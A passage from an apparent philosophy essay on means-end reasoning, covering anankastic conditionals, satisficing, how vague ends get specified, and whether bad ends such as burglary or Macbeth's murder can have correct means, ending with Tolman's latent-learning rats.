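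On this view, consistency still rules out some preferences. If Maurice pictures both evenings and finds that he doesn't mind which he has, then his preferences are circular, and he will lose his three pounds for nothing he cares about. This constraint is weaker than the one Broome wants, because it lets a person care about the colour of a brochure. But Broome is asking whether a Humean can criticise people for being inconsistent, and a reasoner can choose a means without settling that. If it steadily prefers to keep the house, it will cook the pig in the oven, whether or not anyone could justifiably call it irrational for doing otherwise.

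### "Ought to" and "have to"

The difference between finding a means and ranking it shows up in ordinary English. *Anankastic Conditionals and Related Matters* (von Fintel and Iatridou, 2006) discusses an example from the linguist Kjell Johan Sæbø: "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train." Linguists call such sentences anankastic, from the Greek word for necessity. Taken strictly, the sentence means that every way of getting to Harlem involves the A train, which is false, since other subway lines and taxis also go there.

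"If you want to go to Harlem, you ought to take the A train" can be true even if other routes also go there. On von Fintel and Iatridou's account, this is because "ought to" brings in a second ordering that "have to" does not. The end restricts the options to those that reach Harlem, and a further standard, such as speed, comfort or cost, ranks the A train highest among them.

The further standard need not involve the good. If the standard is speed, a reasoner can compare travel times without thinking that punctuality is worthwhile. The ordering does have to suit the traveller, because someone who wants to see the city would be better off on a bus, but that is another fact about what the traveller wants. So the "ought" in statements about means supports only the standard claim.

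Von Fintel and Iatridou also use a pair of sentences from the philosopher R. M. Hare. "If you want sugar in your soup, you should ask the waiter" gives a means of getting sugar. "If you want sugar in your soup, you should see a doctor" is about the desire itself, which may be a symptom of something. The truth of the first sentence depends on waiters and kitchens, not on what makes sweet soup appealing, and this fits the Theoretical Conception rather well.

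Linguists still disagree about how such sentences get their meaning. *A pragmatic solution to anankastic conditionals* (2025) explains that standard accounts of conditionals give the wrong result for the Harlem sentence, because its meaning seems to depend on your going to Harlem, not on your wanting to. Some linguists have proposed a special meaning for "want", and others a hidden "in order to". Finlay, in *‘Ought’: Out of Order*, argues that it was a mistake to include an ordering in the meaning of words like "ought", and that relating them to an end is enough. If Finlay is right, people can still rank the routes to Harlem, but their use of "ought" is not evidence that they need a separate standard to do it.

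### Settling for good enough

Often a reasoner doesn't need to rank the means. Anscombe thought that having several means that would all work was "by far the most common situation for anyone pursuing an objective", and that the end doesn't determine which one a person takes. Someone who wants lunch can eat a sandwich without comparing it with soup.

Some philosophers try to close this gap by including the comparison between means in the end itself. They say a traveller who took the train rather than the bus must have wanted to arrive as comfortably as possible, which only the train would achieve. Small replies that people may take the train for no particular reason. Even someone who takes it because it is more comfortable could have taken the bus because it was cheaper, without giving up any end they started with.

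Small also doubts that people always want the best means. The claim that they do is nearly empty if the only evidence that someone thought a means best is that they took it. Small suggests that always wanting the best may also be a "middle-class pathology" rather than a principle of reason. Small admits to suffering from this pathology, which is an inability to buy anything without agonising over consumer reports.

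Satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, means choosing an option because it is good enough, without looking for the best. The philosopher Michael Byron argues that instrumentalist theories of rationality, as philosophers commonly understand them, cannot consistently allow it. Suppose a cook has two ovens with expected utilities of 9.5 and 9.3, and these figures include everything the cook cares about, even the bother of comparing ovens. The cook then has no reason to choose the worse one. If the cook stops comparing because more research would lose more utility than it gained, the cook is still trying to get the most utility overall. So people who settle for good enough seem to be either looking for the best after all or knowingly choosing what they like less.

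An instrumentalist can avoid the problem by requiring only that the means work, not that they be the best. If an end is a set of outcomes any of which would count as success, then a cook whose end is a roast pig makes no mistake in using either of two ovens that would produce one. This is close to Anscombe's view of means. It is a concession, though, because many instrumentalists think that rationality consists in taking the most efficient means.

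Settling for less than the best brings back the original problem, though. If any action with a 90 per cent chance of producing dinner is good enough, then so is burning down the house. The reasoner still has to consider whole outcomes, perhaps by accepting any action with an expected utility of at least 5. Using the oven meets that threshold, while burning down the house falls nearly a thousand short. The reasoner can apply this test without an evaluative concept, because "good enough" here means only that a number is high enough.

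Somebody has to decide when a means is good enough. A cook can stop looking for a better recipe when hunger makes waiting unpleasant. But someone trying to make up for missing a friend's wedding can't rely on their feelings in this way, because they may feel relieved long before they have done enough.

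## Ends that are filled in while reasoning

Someone who wants to make up for missing a friend's wedding has to decide what that would involve. It might be a present, a long letter or a weekend looking after the couple's dog. Until they have some idea which, they can't search for ways to do it. A good holiday, a fair settlement and an interesting job are vague in the same way. Philosophers call making such an end more definite "specification", and knowledge of causes alone doesn't seem enough to do it.

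### Specifying an end and finding a cause

Suppose Ruth wants to take her elderly father on a good holiday. She looks for somewhere warm by the sea and finds cheap flights to Crete and a hotel with a view. Then she reads that the hotel is at the top of ninety steps, and her father has a new hip. She could look for a hotel with a lift, but she starts to wonder why she wanted the sea at all. Her father used to work on cargo ships and can watch a harbour for hours, so she gives up on warmth and settles on a harbour town in the north of Norway. One way to get there is the coastal ferry, which takes days and calls at dozens of harbours. As she reads the timetable, she realises that they could just stay on board, so she books two cabins near the lift.

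Much of this is ordinary means-end reasoning. Flights get people to Crete, steps are hard on a new hip, and a phone call secures a cabin. But if all goes well, the week on the ferry is the good holiday, rather than a cause of it in the way that a phone call is the cause of a booking.

Specification can go wrong even when the causal reasoning is perfect. Suppose Ruth's father enjoys every day of the holiday, just as she expected, but a year later she decides she should have taken him to see his brother in Canada while both were still alive. Her predictions were right, but she was mistaken about what would make a holiday good for him that year. If he had instead been bored by Wednesday, one could say that she made a causal mistake, since she wrongly predicted that the ships would entertain him.

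Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, seems to leave this step out. He thought that people stop asking how to do something once they have traced the chain of causes back to themselves, and that what they choose is a means to an end. That fits the phone call, the point at which Ruth can act. Kolnai took the opposite view in "Deliberation Is of Ends". If his example of the consultant physician shows that finding means is not practical deliberation, only ends remain to deliberate about. A travel agent with no interest in Ruth's father could have found the flights, the steps and the ferry, but it was up to Ruth to decide that ships mattered more than sunshine.

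Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, reads Aristotle more generously. He takes Aristotle's phrase "toward the end" to cover constitutive means, such as Ruth's week on the ferry, as well as causal means, such as a cloak in cold weather. On Wiggins's account, people usually start with a very vague description of what they want, and the hard part is finding a more specific one that is both adequate and practicable. They then look for causes, and if they run into trouble they may have to try another description, as Ruth did at the ninety steps. Metapsychology's *Varieties of Practical Reasoning*, a review of the collection that reprinted both papers, describes as "surely correct" the objection that the usual picture of means-end reasoning treats the end as fixed.

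No score specifies what a good holiday consists of, as one does for a sonata, and Wiggins doubted that a universal rule could do so. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, replies that a person could have a single highest end without having such a rule. But Crifasi agrees that practical wisdom would still need "situational appreciation", which is roughly the ability to see what matters in the circumstances. That ability seems to require evaluative concepts. Aristotle, as Wiggins reads him, would agree, since he thinks that specifying ends belongs to practical wisdom and that people wish for the good because they think it good.

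There may be less demanding ways to specify an end. Richardson, in *Practical reasoning about final ends*, argues that people can settle their ends rationally, and the dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends* proposes "fit" as the test of a good specification. If fit means fit with the person's other ends, a merely instrumental reasoner could check much of it, for instance that the ferry doesn't clash with Ruth's job or empty her savings. But the easiest way to make ends fit together is to specify each one so that it requires very little. An afternoon in the garden with a flask of tea would fit the rest of Ruth's life better than the ferry does. Something other than fit has to rule it out as a good holiday, such as Ruth's disappointment at the thought of it, or her judgement that her father deserves better.

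### Can a possible means change the end?

Ruth first thought of travel as something to put up with for the sake of a holiday, but the ferry changed her mind. *A phenomenological argument against instrumentalism* (2022), an article in the *European Journal of Philosophy*, builds an argument on experiences like this. It defines instrumentalism as the view that good practical reasoning need only find suitable means to ends that are already in place. The article argues that considering an exemplary means can change someone's concept of the end within a single episode of deliberation, because whenever people apply a concept to a particular thing, the thing may be such an exemplary case that it gives the concept new meaning. If this can happen to an end while someone is looking for means to it, instrumentalism is false.

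Instrumentalists usually answer such objections, as the article acknowledges, by redescribing the reasoning as a series of episodes. In the first, Ruth wants to stay in a harbour town and finds a ferry that goes there. In the second, she wants a week on the ferry and finds that she can book it by phone. Each episode is ordinary means-end reasoning, and the only unusual thing is that she has a new end in the second.

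If the timetable merely caused her to want something new, as the smell of a bakery can make someone want bread, then she didn't reason her way from one end to the other, and she couldn't have made the change well or badly. Yet an advertisement for a cruise ship with a casino might also have changed her end, and most people would say that she had then made the change badly, because she had lost track of what she was trying to do.

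The instrumentalist can explain this by saying that Ruth's end all along was to give her father a week he would enjoy. The harbour town was a means to that, the ferry is a better means, and the casino would be a worse one. This seems right in Ruth's case. The instrumentalist doesn't have to claim that the ferry causes the holiday. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, Vogler's "calculative view" counts something as a reason for a step if it shows that the step leads towards the end point of an action or is part of a larger whole.

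The reply is less convincing when the supposed standing end is too vague to favour one plan over another. Suppose three sisters are comparing churches for their mother's memorial when a cousin suggests that everyone bring a dish from the mother's handwritten recipe book. The sisters had thought of the memorial as a way of saying goodbye, and now they think of it as a way of keeping something of hers going. They wanted to honour her all along, but that end doesn't favour the recipes over a church. The end of keeping something of hers going does, but they didn't seem to be pursuing it while they were comparing churches.

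An instrumentalist could insist that the sisters had wanted this all along without noticing. Desires can be narrower than the words people use for them, as Millie's desire for milk was, so perhaps picturing the recipes would have delighted the sisters at any point. This is hard to refute, because picturing the recipes vividly is also a way of considering an exemplary means. The instrumentalist will say that the sisters' delight revealed what they wanted, the critic will say that it changed what they wanted, and it isn't clear what evidence could decide between them.

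Even if the critic is right, that doesn't refute the Theoretical Conception. McDowell accepts it without being an instrumentalist, because he thinks that recognising worthy ends is a separate achievement. An example can also change a concept without anyone judging that anything is good. European naturalists eventually learned from the platypus that a mammal can lay eggs. But the platypus is a surprising mammal rather than an exemplary one, and a lot depends on what "exemplary" means here. The sisters were using an evaluative concept if the recipes changed their idea of a memorial because they recognised an especially good one, but they may not have been if they simply liked the suggestion and began to look for others like it.

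### Tenenbaum on ends that stay vague

Perhaps many ends never have to become definite. Tenenbaum's book *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) offers a theory of instrumental rationality designed for ends that are vague and take a long time to achieve, such as writing a book. In a blog post about it, *Rational Powers in Action II*, Tenenbaum considers a person who wants to fulfill their professional duties and also to read novels. Neither end fully specifies what would be acceptable, and the two ends don't determine whether a life with 3,182 novels and barely adequate work is better than one with 3,181 novels and slightly more work.

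A theory based on expected utility requires an answer to that question, and Tenenbaum thinks real people don't have one. Under such a theory, a passenger who spaces out on the subway to work is also at fault, because at every moment they could have been grading a paper, reading or moving to a slightly better seat. Tenenbaum holds that the passenger is riding the subway to get to work and is perfectly rational in doing so.

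The theory starts from what people are doing, where other theories start from desires or preferences. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, sets out its principle of derivation, which in simplified form is:

- You are pursuing A.
- Pursuing B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ together is a sufficient means to pursuing A.
- So pursue each of B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ while pursuing the others.

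The means must not be trivial, and a parallel principle covers means that only contribute to the end. A principle of coherence also requires people who realise that they can't achieve all their ends to give up at least one of those that conflict. Tenenbaum holds that instrumental rationality has no other basic principles. In particular, a theory of it should not prescribe what people care about, a restriction Tenenbaum calls the Toleration Constraint.

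If someone takes ten years to write a book, Tenenbaum's theory assesses their rationality over the whole ten years. Taking one Tuesday off isn't irrational, because no single day off will keep the book from being finished. But an author who takes every day off for ten years has been irrational over the decade, though perhaps not on any particular day. We can see this without knowing exactly how many days off would be too many. Tenenbaum therefore denies that a person's rationality over a period is determined by their rationality at each moment in it.

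A reasoner needs some clear cases of success that are within reach, but doesn't have to settle the borderline cases. This is a good answer to O'Connell's claim that only a determinate end can have means. A child who wants to make a heap of sand doesn't have to know the smallest number of grains that makes a heap, and can keep shovelling until the sand is obviously one. In the same way, an author can aim at something that would obviously be a book.

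Brunero's first objection is that the theory applies only once someone has started acting, which is too late. Someone has decided to swim in a race tomorrow and knows that they have to register online. Registration is about to close, and they don't intend to register. This is irrational, but they haven't yet done anything in pursuit of the race, so it is unclear how a theory about what people are doing can explain why. Tenenbaum could reply that actions can have gaps. A person who stops to check on the cat is still baking a cake, so perhaps the pursuit of the race began with the decision and has a gap at the start. Brunero answers that if the swimmer never does anything about the race, there is no larger action for the gap to belong to.

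Brunero suggests letting both actions and intentions for the future set the standard, without weakening the theory much. Any account of vague ends probably needs this change, because people often think about what kind of holiday they want long before they look anything up.

The second objection is to Tenenbaum's claim that people are irrational if they knowingly fail to pursue some sufficient means to an end they are pursuing. Brunero imagines Principled Patty, who chairs a philosophy department and wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. The only means she knows would work is blackmailing the dean. She seems perfectly rational when she refuses to do that and instead lobbies a committee and writes a careful request, without being sure that either will help.

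Tenenbaum's discussion of similar cases suggests that Patty's end is now only to try to get a hire, and lobbying is enough for trying. Brunero finds this unnatural, since Patty wants a logician and would not say that she is pursuing an attempt to get one. If she succeeds, people will say that she was getting a hire. Describing her end as trying also hides conflicts between ends. As department chair, Patty joins the hiring committee as soon as a hire is approved, so she can't get a hire and stay off the committee, though she can try to get one and stay off it.

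It also excuses too much. Phobic Patty could get her hire by picking up some paperwork from Mathematics Hall, but she is terrified of the building, so she lobbies the committee too. She is as unwilling as Principled Patty to take the means that would work, yet Brunero thinks she is irrational. Principled Patty has good reasons for refusing, and the principles of derivation and coherence are not enough to identify good reasons.

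Specifying the end more fully seems to offer another answer to Brunero's objection. Maybe Principled Patty wants an honest hire, so blackmail was never a means to her end. O'Connell could welcome this, but Phobic Patty can also say that she wants a hire that doesn't involve Mathematics Hall. To accept one specification and reject the other, we need some view about which refusals make sense. Still, both women know what would get them a logician, so the objection is a problem for a theory of who is rational, and much less of a problem for the idea that a reasoner could find the means without evaluative concepts.

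On Tenenbaum's theory, a rational action pursues sufficient means to an acceptable determination of the end. Because of the Toleration Constraint, the theory can't specify what is acceptable, so whoever is pursuing the end has to supply the standard. This is easy with a heap of sand, because more sand makes it more clearly a heap, but for a good holiday Ruth has to know what there should be more of. The principles explain how an end can guide action while its borders stay vague, but they don't solve the harder problem of what it takes to recognise the clear cases.

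### Rules, examples and targets

A merely instrumental reasoner could sometimes recognise effective means because somebody has supplied a rule, an example or a measurable target. Two brothers who want a fair settlement of their mother's estate could split it equally by market value, which takes a valuation and some arithmetic. Or one brother could divide her things into two piles and let the other choose, so that each needs to know only which things he prefers. They could also copy a settlement that worked for their cousins, or aim for any agreement that both will sign by Christmas.

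All of these can fail in a case nobody had in mind. Say one brother gave up work for six years to nurse their mother. A rule could allow for this by paying him a wage out of the estate, but someone has to see that nursing deserves payment before writing that rule. The cousins' settlement might help if one of them also nursed a parent, but perhaps that cousin lived rent-free in the parent's house. Whether the cases are alike in the way that matters depends on what made the earlier settlement fair. And an exhausted brother may sign anything, so bullying him would be an effective way to meet the Christmas target.

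"Fair" is an evaluative concept, so a reasoner without evaluative concepts would pursue a stand-in for a fair settlement. It could improve the stand-in by predicting what a respected aunt would call fair, just as the babysitter could predict what the parents would object to, but only as long as there is an aunt whose judgments it can predict.

A holiday is easier to plan if it only has to be enjoyable. Elijah Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), discusses attending to pleasure as a way of finding out what is desirable in itself. A merely instrumental reasoner couldn't draw conclusions about desirability, but it could use the same evidence to work out what somebody will enjoy. It might at first make mistakes, such as booking the seaside hotel that Ruth's father loved in 1987 when what he loved was being there with his wife, but it could learn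 this fact about him. It could also manage to write a book if the goal is 80,000 words that a publisher will accept. If the book has to be worth reading, the reasoner has to rely on somebody else's opinion again.

A reasoner without evaluative concepts would also be unable to think of a change in its ends as an improvement. When Ruth decides that she should have taken her father to Canada, she thinks she has understood something about what a good holiday would have been. The reasoner might also choose Canada the following year, perhaps because it had come to like the thought of the two brothers together more than the thought of ships. It would then have a different end and could find the flights as easily as Ruth could.

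## Whether there are correct means to bad ends

A burglar who finds out when a family goes on holiday, and plans the burglary for then, seems to have found a good means to a bad end. If O'Connell's goodness claim is true, the burglar has not, because a bad end has no correct means.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines cleverness as the ability to take the steps that achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. He says it deserves praise if the goal is noble but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. He argues that practical wisdom requires both cleverness and goodness, because practical reasoning starts from a view about what is best, and wickedness makes people mistaken about that.

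According to *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, Greek speakers generally applied the word for cleverness to people who got their way by deception. Aristotle dropped this association and used the word for an ability that can serve any goal.

Russell (2023) follows the usual reading, on which virtue gives a person the right goal and practical wisdom correctly identifies what leads to it. People can therefore act badly either by aiming at the wrong thing or by deliberating poorly about the right one. Russell is interested in people who mean well but deliberate poorly, whereas the clever villain has a bad goal and deliberates well about how to reach it.

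*Desire and Great Power in the Gorgias* describes a similar division in Plato. Socrates says that tyrants put people to death and seize their property because they think it will make them better off. Whether they are right depends on whether the killing is an effective means to their end and whether the end is worth pursuing. A tyrant could be right about the means and wrong about the end.

Aristotle comes close to stating the ordinary view of the burglar. He says that a clever bad man will get what he set out to get, "so that he will have deliberated correctly", although he gets a great evil. Aristotle denies that this is excellence in deliberation, which has to attain something good. But he adds that people can deliberate well either without qualification or with reference to a particular end. This seems to allow that a burglar can deliberate well about burglary, though not about how to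 live.

### Good ends reached in bad ways

O'Connell found a version of the goodness claim in Agnes Callard's chapter "Aristotle on Deliberation", in *The Routledge handbook of practical reason* (Sylvan and Chang, 2021). The chapter's abstract does conclude that, for Aristotle, only people of good character can deliberate well, but the argument for this differs from O'Connell's.

Callard compares deliberation to geometry. Someone constructing a square inside a circle must follow the rules of construction, or they will only have drawn something that looks like a square. Similarly, a person deliberating about health or wealth must obtain it in a way that keeps it good for them. On Callard's reading, health and wealth that someone gets viciously are no longer good for that person. Like Hume, Aristotle thought that deliberation holds the end fixed, but he also thought that it takes good character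 to avoid spoiling the end while pursuing it.

On Callard's view, a merchant who gets rich by cheating his partners has the money, but not what a good person wants from money. This claim is about good ends reached in bad ways, while O'Connell's is about ends that are bad from the start, such as murder. Someone could accept everything in Callard's abstract and still think that cheating was an effective way for the merchant to get the money.

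Natali (2014), in *The Book on Wisdom*, is closer to O'Connell and holds that correct desire and true reasoning must go together "if there is to be an action". In W. D. Ross's translation, however, Aristotle says that both are necessary for the choice to be good. This allows for a bad choice in which the reasoning is true and only the desire is wrong.

*Reason in Action in Aristotle* contrasts playing golf with speaking a language. A beginner who copies a good golfer badly may still get a hole in one. But someone who perfectly copies the sounds of a Spanish speaker isn't speaking Spanish, because the sounds don't express knowledge of the language. The article argues that acting justly is like speaking Spanish, so a person without practical wisdom can at most do something that looks just. If so, some good ends are out of a bad person's reach. But burglary is like golf, because a burglar who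 gets the jewels has succeeded, whatever the burglar's character.

### O'Connell's case for the goodness claim

O'Connell holds that for bad ends there is "no answer to the question 'How?'" People do bad things on purpose, so O'Connell has to explain what they are doing if they are not taking means to their ends.

O'Connell starts from the determinacy argument, according to which an end has no means until the agent connects it with a final end that makes it definite. O'Connell thinks this already requires the final end to be good, so a villain who lacks a good end has "nothing to draw on" in carrying out a plan. In O'Connell's view, anyone who says the final end need not actually be good is rejecting the determinacy argument.

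A false belief about what is good can also make an end definite. Suppose a man fights a duel because he believes that honour requires it, but he is wrong, and nothing about honour makes it good to shoot at someone over an insult. He can still use his idea of honour to work out a lot about how to proceed. He has to send a challenge through a friend, stand at the agreed distance and wait for the signal, and he must not shoot his opponent in the back the night before. O'Connell could answer that the duelling code takes its content from real goods, such as courage and fair play. Perhaps it does, but then a person with a bad end can draw on those goods enough to find the means to it.

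O'Connell explains bad actions by comparing them with pointless ones, such as kicking a stone for no reason, which only seem to have a structure of means and ends. On this account, bad actions are pointless too, but the agent mistakenly thinks they have a point, and they should be avoided, whereas the kick is harmless.

O'Connell argues that the murderer's reasoning looks correct because we can describe much of it neutrally. A man on his way to kill someone may also be heading to the train station, as honest travellers do every day, and there are better and worse ways of getting there. When he takes the right road, we credit him with good reasoning about murder, but the standards he seems to meet are those for innocent travel.

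O'Connell still counts the murder as an action, and the murderer as responsible for it. On this view, a good action is a successful exercise of practical reason and a murder is a failed exercise of the same capacity, much as seeing something that isn't there is a failed exercise of the capacity to see.

### Macbeth's daggers

Shakespeare's Macbeth kills the king with two daggers belonging to the king's grooms, whom Lady Macbeth has drugged so that they will sleep through the murder and take the blame. In his panic, Macbeth walks off with the daggers. Lady Macbeth sees that this will ruin the plan and returns them to the grooms.

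The goodness claim implies that Lady Macbeth had nothing to correct. She believed that the daggers had to be beside the grooms, but on this view that was no better a place for them than her husband's hands. This is very hard to accept, because she was right about what would happen if people found him holding them.

O'Connell asks what could make one murder more perfect than another. People usually call a murder perfect if the murderer gets away with it. O'Connell replies that getting away with murder can only be better if murder is a good thing to do anyway, and that if nothing makes murder good, no murder is a better example than another.

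A killer who bitterly regrets the murder a minute later may still want to avoid being hanged. Lady Macbeth also has a more specific aim. She wants her husband to be king, which requires people to think that somebody else committed the murder. We can judge her plan by whether it serves that aim without thinking that the murder is good in any way.

O'Connell also appeals to the idea that there is no right way to do something heinous. People who say this usually mean that nobody should do it at all, not that every method is equally likely to work. A fire investigator may think that there is no right way to burn down a school and still conclude that the arsonist did it competently.

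O'Connell considers a further objection: if the standards of a murder are imaginary, the murder ought to be imaginary too. O'Connell replies that murder only requires intentionally killing an innocent person, and that the killing can be intentional as long as the agent believes it has a point. That explains why Macbeth thought he was carrying out a plan, but not why the plan worked. If stabbing the king was not a means to killing him, his death starts to look like a coincidence.

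The comparison with illusion fits another part of the play much better. Once Lady Macbeth is queen, she finds that getting what she wanted has not made her content. She was under an illusion about what the crown was worth, though not about how to get it. Socrates' tyrants make the same kind of mistake.

### The thief and the rescuer

O'Connell considers a thief who breaks into a car for a wallet and a rescuer who breaks into it in the same way to resuscitate the owner. Most people would say that some of their reasoning is identical and equally good. O'Connell calls this a "highest common factor" view, a term from the philosophy of perception for the view that someone who sees a table and someone who hallucinates one have the same evidence that a table is there. Disjunctivists deny this. They hold that seeing the table puts a person in a position to know that it is there, and that hallucinating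 one does not. O'Connell likewise thinks that the rescuer has found a means and that the thief only seems to have found one.

Suppose the thief knows that a car's side window breaks more easily near the edge than in the middle. If the thief tells the rescuer this, the rescuer can use it too. The rescuer might choose a different window to avoid showering the owner with glass, while the thief doesn't want anyone to hear. So O'Connell is right that their purposes affect which method would suit them. But it is true for both of them that the window breaks more easily near the edge.

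Suppose the thief has already raised the hammer when they notice that the owner isn't breathing, and decide to save the owner instead. On the goodness claim, there is a correct way to break the window only once the thief decides to save the owner. Yet the thief doesn't need to learn anything new about how to hit it. O'Connell would say that breaking a window is a neutral description, and that the thief was relying all along on standards that belong to good actions. But if the thief can rely on them successfully, it is unclear what the thief lacks.

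Disjunctivists also have a motive that doesn't apply to the car. They worry that if seeing and hallucinating provide the same evidence, a sceptic can ask how anyone ever knows that there is a table. But the rescuer's knowledge of glass is no less secure if the thief has the same knowledge.

### A detective who hates the plan

A detective has found a notebook in which a man plans to kill someone who humiliated his father. She thinks the plan is wicked, but reconstructs it to stop him. The man has ruled out poison because he wants his victim to know who is killing him. He has picked the anniversary of the humiliation, which is a Sunday, and intends to escape on the 6.40 train. The detective checks the timetable and finds the 6.40 doesn't run on Sundays.

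The detective's ability resembles what Aristotle calls understanding. He distinguishes it from practical wisdom, which issues commands about what to do, while understanding "only judges". People with understanding can judge soundly what someone else says about practical matters, much as the detective can judge the man's plan without adopting it.

O'Connell might say that she is only working out what the man believes to be a means. That explains how she knows he will avoid poison, but not how she knows that the train isn't a way of escaping, since he believes that it is. His mistake about the timetable makes his plan worse, because it leaves him on an empty platform. It would not make the plan worse if there were no correct means to his end.

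She doesn't need any of his values to find this mistake, because she only has to know that he wants to get away. To judge the rest of the plan, she has to consider what he cares about. Suppose she learns that the intended victim has a few weeks to live. She can't tell from the notebook whether the man would still bother to kill the victim, so she has to imagine what revenge means to him and whether killing a dying man would seem to him just or pointless. She borrows his values to do this, roughly as an actor does, without believing that revenge is good.

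She can do this partly because she has been humiliated herself and has her own ideas about justice. So her success is good evidence against the goodness claim, but much weaker evidence that a reasoner with no evaluative concepts could understand the whole plan.

### Whether a bad end is like a false premise

Anscombe explained how people can reason well towards bad ends. An argument can be valid with a false premise, because validity concerns only whether the conclusion follows. For example, if all fish can fly and a trout is a fish, then a trout can fly. Anscombe thought that the goodness of the end plays the same role in practical reasoning that the truth of the premises plays in theoretical reasoning. Someone with a bad end can therefore reason validly by finding real means to it.

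O'Connell replies that a false premise might have been true, but a bad end could not have been good. Picking up an apple is usually fine, but picking up yours without permission is theft, and O'Connell thinks that this action could not have been good. Picking it up with your permission would be a different action. So a bad end is more like a contradiction than an ordinary false belief, and people who reason from a contradiction only seem to draw conclusions. O'Connell concludes that a practical inference from a bad end can have "no good quality".

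This can't be true of every bad end. Suppose the rescuer breaks the car window and finds that the owner was only asleep. Breaking in was bad, since it destroyed a window and frightened the owner. But it was bad only because of an ordinary fact about the owner's health, and would have been good if the owner had been ill. Anscombe's comparison fits this case exactly. O'Connell could insist that breaking in to reach a sick person is a different action from breaking in to reach a sleeping one, but then we could equally say that a premise about a sick person is a different premise when the person is well.

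For ends like murder, which may be bad in any circumstances, O'Connell's reply is more plausible. Even here, though, it depends on the claim that nobody can reason well from something that could not be true, and mathematicians do so all the time. Here is a standard proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers:

1. Suppose there is a largest prime number.
2. Multiply together all the primes up to and including that one, and add 1.
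3. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1.
4. So some larger prime must divide the result, or the result is itself a larger prime.
5. This contradicts the supposition, so there is no largest prime.

The supposition in the first step could not have been true. But the reasoning from it is good, and a student who forgot to add 1 would have made a mistake.

O'Connell could point out that the mathematician only supposes that there is a largest prime, whereas the murderer is committed to murder. But a crank who sincerely believed in a largest prime could follow the same first four steps and would be reasoning well. O'Connell might also say that in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a bad end would likewise make all means equally good. But mathematicians can still tell a proof from a mistake, just as Lady Macbeth could still tell that the daggers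 were in the wrong place.

In an essay in *Human Life, Action and Ethics*, Anscombe asks what kind of falsehood is special to bad practical thinking. The passage of Aristotle she discusses says that a person who decides to do something aims at doing well. This suggests that the thief's false thought is that stealing the wallet is a way of doing well. If so, the thief's thought about the edge of the window can still be true.

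### The sensible knave

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a "sensible knave" who thinks that honesty is usually the best policy but takes advantage of the exceptions. Hume admitted that it would be hard to convince such a person by argument. He replied that knaves give up their peace of mind and their good opinion of themselves for worthless trinkets. He also observed that people who mean to cheat in moderation often get greedy and give themselves away.

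O'Connell thinks that a knave who reasons perfectly well about means is unintelligible. That would make Hume's problem much easier than Hume thought. But Hume's remark about greedy knaves makes sense only if a less greedy knave would have chosen better means, and the people a careful knave cheats do lose their money.

In *Reasonably Vicious* (2002), Candace Vogler, who later advised O'Connell's dissertation, argued that such a person is possible. Vogler took from Thomas Aquinas the idea that an action can be desirable because it is pleasant, useful or fitting, and argued that people who do wrong often act for these kinds of reasons. Vogler held that without Aquinas's theology, we have no uncontroversial way to show that wrongdoing must be contrary to reason.

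This suggests an easy way to keep much of the determinacy argument while allowing that villains can find means. We could say that some good aspect of a bad action gives it its structure. The thief, for example, may want the wallet to pay the rent, and having somewhere to live really is good. O'Connell rejects this suggestion, arguing that the goodness that matters is goodness all things considered, because that is the kind that settles whether to do something. A bad action is one to avoid, and nobody can both pursue and avoid the same action.

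But a person's reason for pursuing an end can make the end definite without making it right to pursue. If the thief has to pay 600 pounds in rent by Friday, that settles how much the thief needs and how soon, even if stealing is wrong all things considered.

### Weak will and the conception claim

Most of these cases don't count against the conception claim, because the agents still conceive of their ends as good, even though each is wrong about something. The duellist thinks that defending his honour is good, Lady Macbeth thinks that the crown is worth having, and the rescuer thinks that the owner needs help. Anscombe's comparison with false premises even fits the claim, since people who argue from a false premise usually believe it. O'Connell's 2024 abstract says that an agent's reasons reveal "what they take the good of their ends to be". This requires only that agents have a view of what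 is good about their ends, and that view can be wrong.

Weakness of will is a harder case for the view that finding effective means requires a concept of what is worth pursuing. Aristotle's remark about the clever bad man also covers people who lack self-control and know they should act otherwise. Suppose someone on a strict diet gets out of bed at midnight, remembers that the petrol station sells doughnuts, and drives there, thinking the whole way that they should have stayed in bed. They have found the means to a doughnut without thinking that eating one is good all things considered.

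Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, describes two conflicting tendencies. One, which Wallace calls "moralizing", is to think that people are required to take the means only to ends they endorse as good or desirable. The other is to recognise that people can show a kind of instrumental rationality in pursuing ends they don't endorse. The driver seems to show this rationality, and would show less of it by driving to a closed petrol station.

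A defender of the conception claim can say that the driver still sees something good in the doughnut, such as its taste. This is sensible, but O'Connell can't easily say it after insisting that only goodness all things considered can give an action its structure. If an end needs that kind of goodness, the driver couldn't have found the petrol station. If an end only has to seem good in some way, the thief's need for rent is enough too, and the argument no longer leads from the conception claim to the goodness claim.

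Even a villain who embraces evil as evil may satisfy the weaker version. In *Paradise Lost*, Milton's Satan declares "Evil, be thou my good" and plans the ruin of humanity with great skill. Anscombe thought we can still ask him what is good about evil being his good, and that he could intelligibly answer that he keeps his liberty by refusing to submit. To refute the conception claim, we would need someone who plans just as well but sees nothing good in any of their ends. Philosophers have sometimes looked for such a person among people with psychopathy.

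## Evidence from animals and from people with impaired valuing

No known creature finds means while valuing nothing at all. Rats and people with psychopathy, for example, both want things. But experiments on animals and studies of people with impaired valuing can show whether a creature can know how to get something without caring about it.

### Rats that learned a maze without food

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik put hungry rats into a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time and made fewer errors over time. A second group never found food and kept making many errors. A third found nothing for ten days and then found food on day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a figure from a psychology textbook, the third group did as well on day 12 as the first.

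A single meal could hardly have taught the rats the whole route. Tolman concluded that they had already formed a "cognitive map" of the maze but had not used it until they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning. Much like the person who read about locks out of curiosity and later got locked out, the rats had learned something before they had a use for it.

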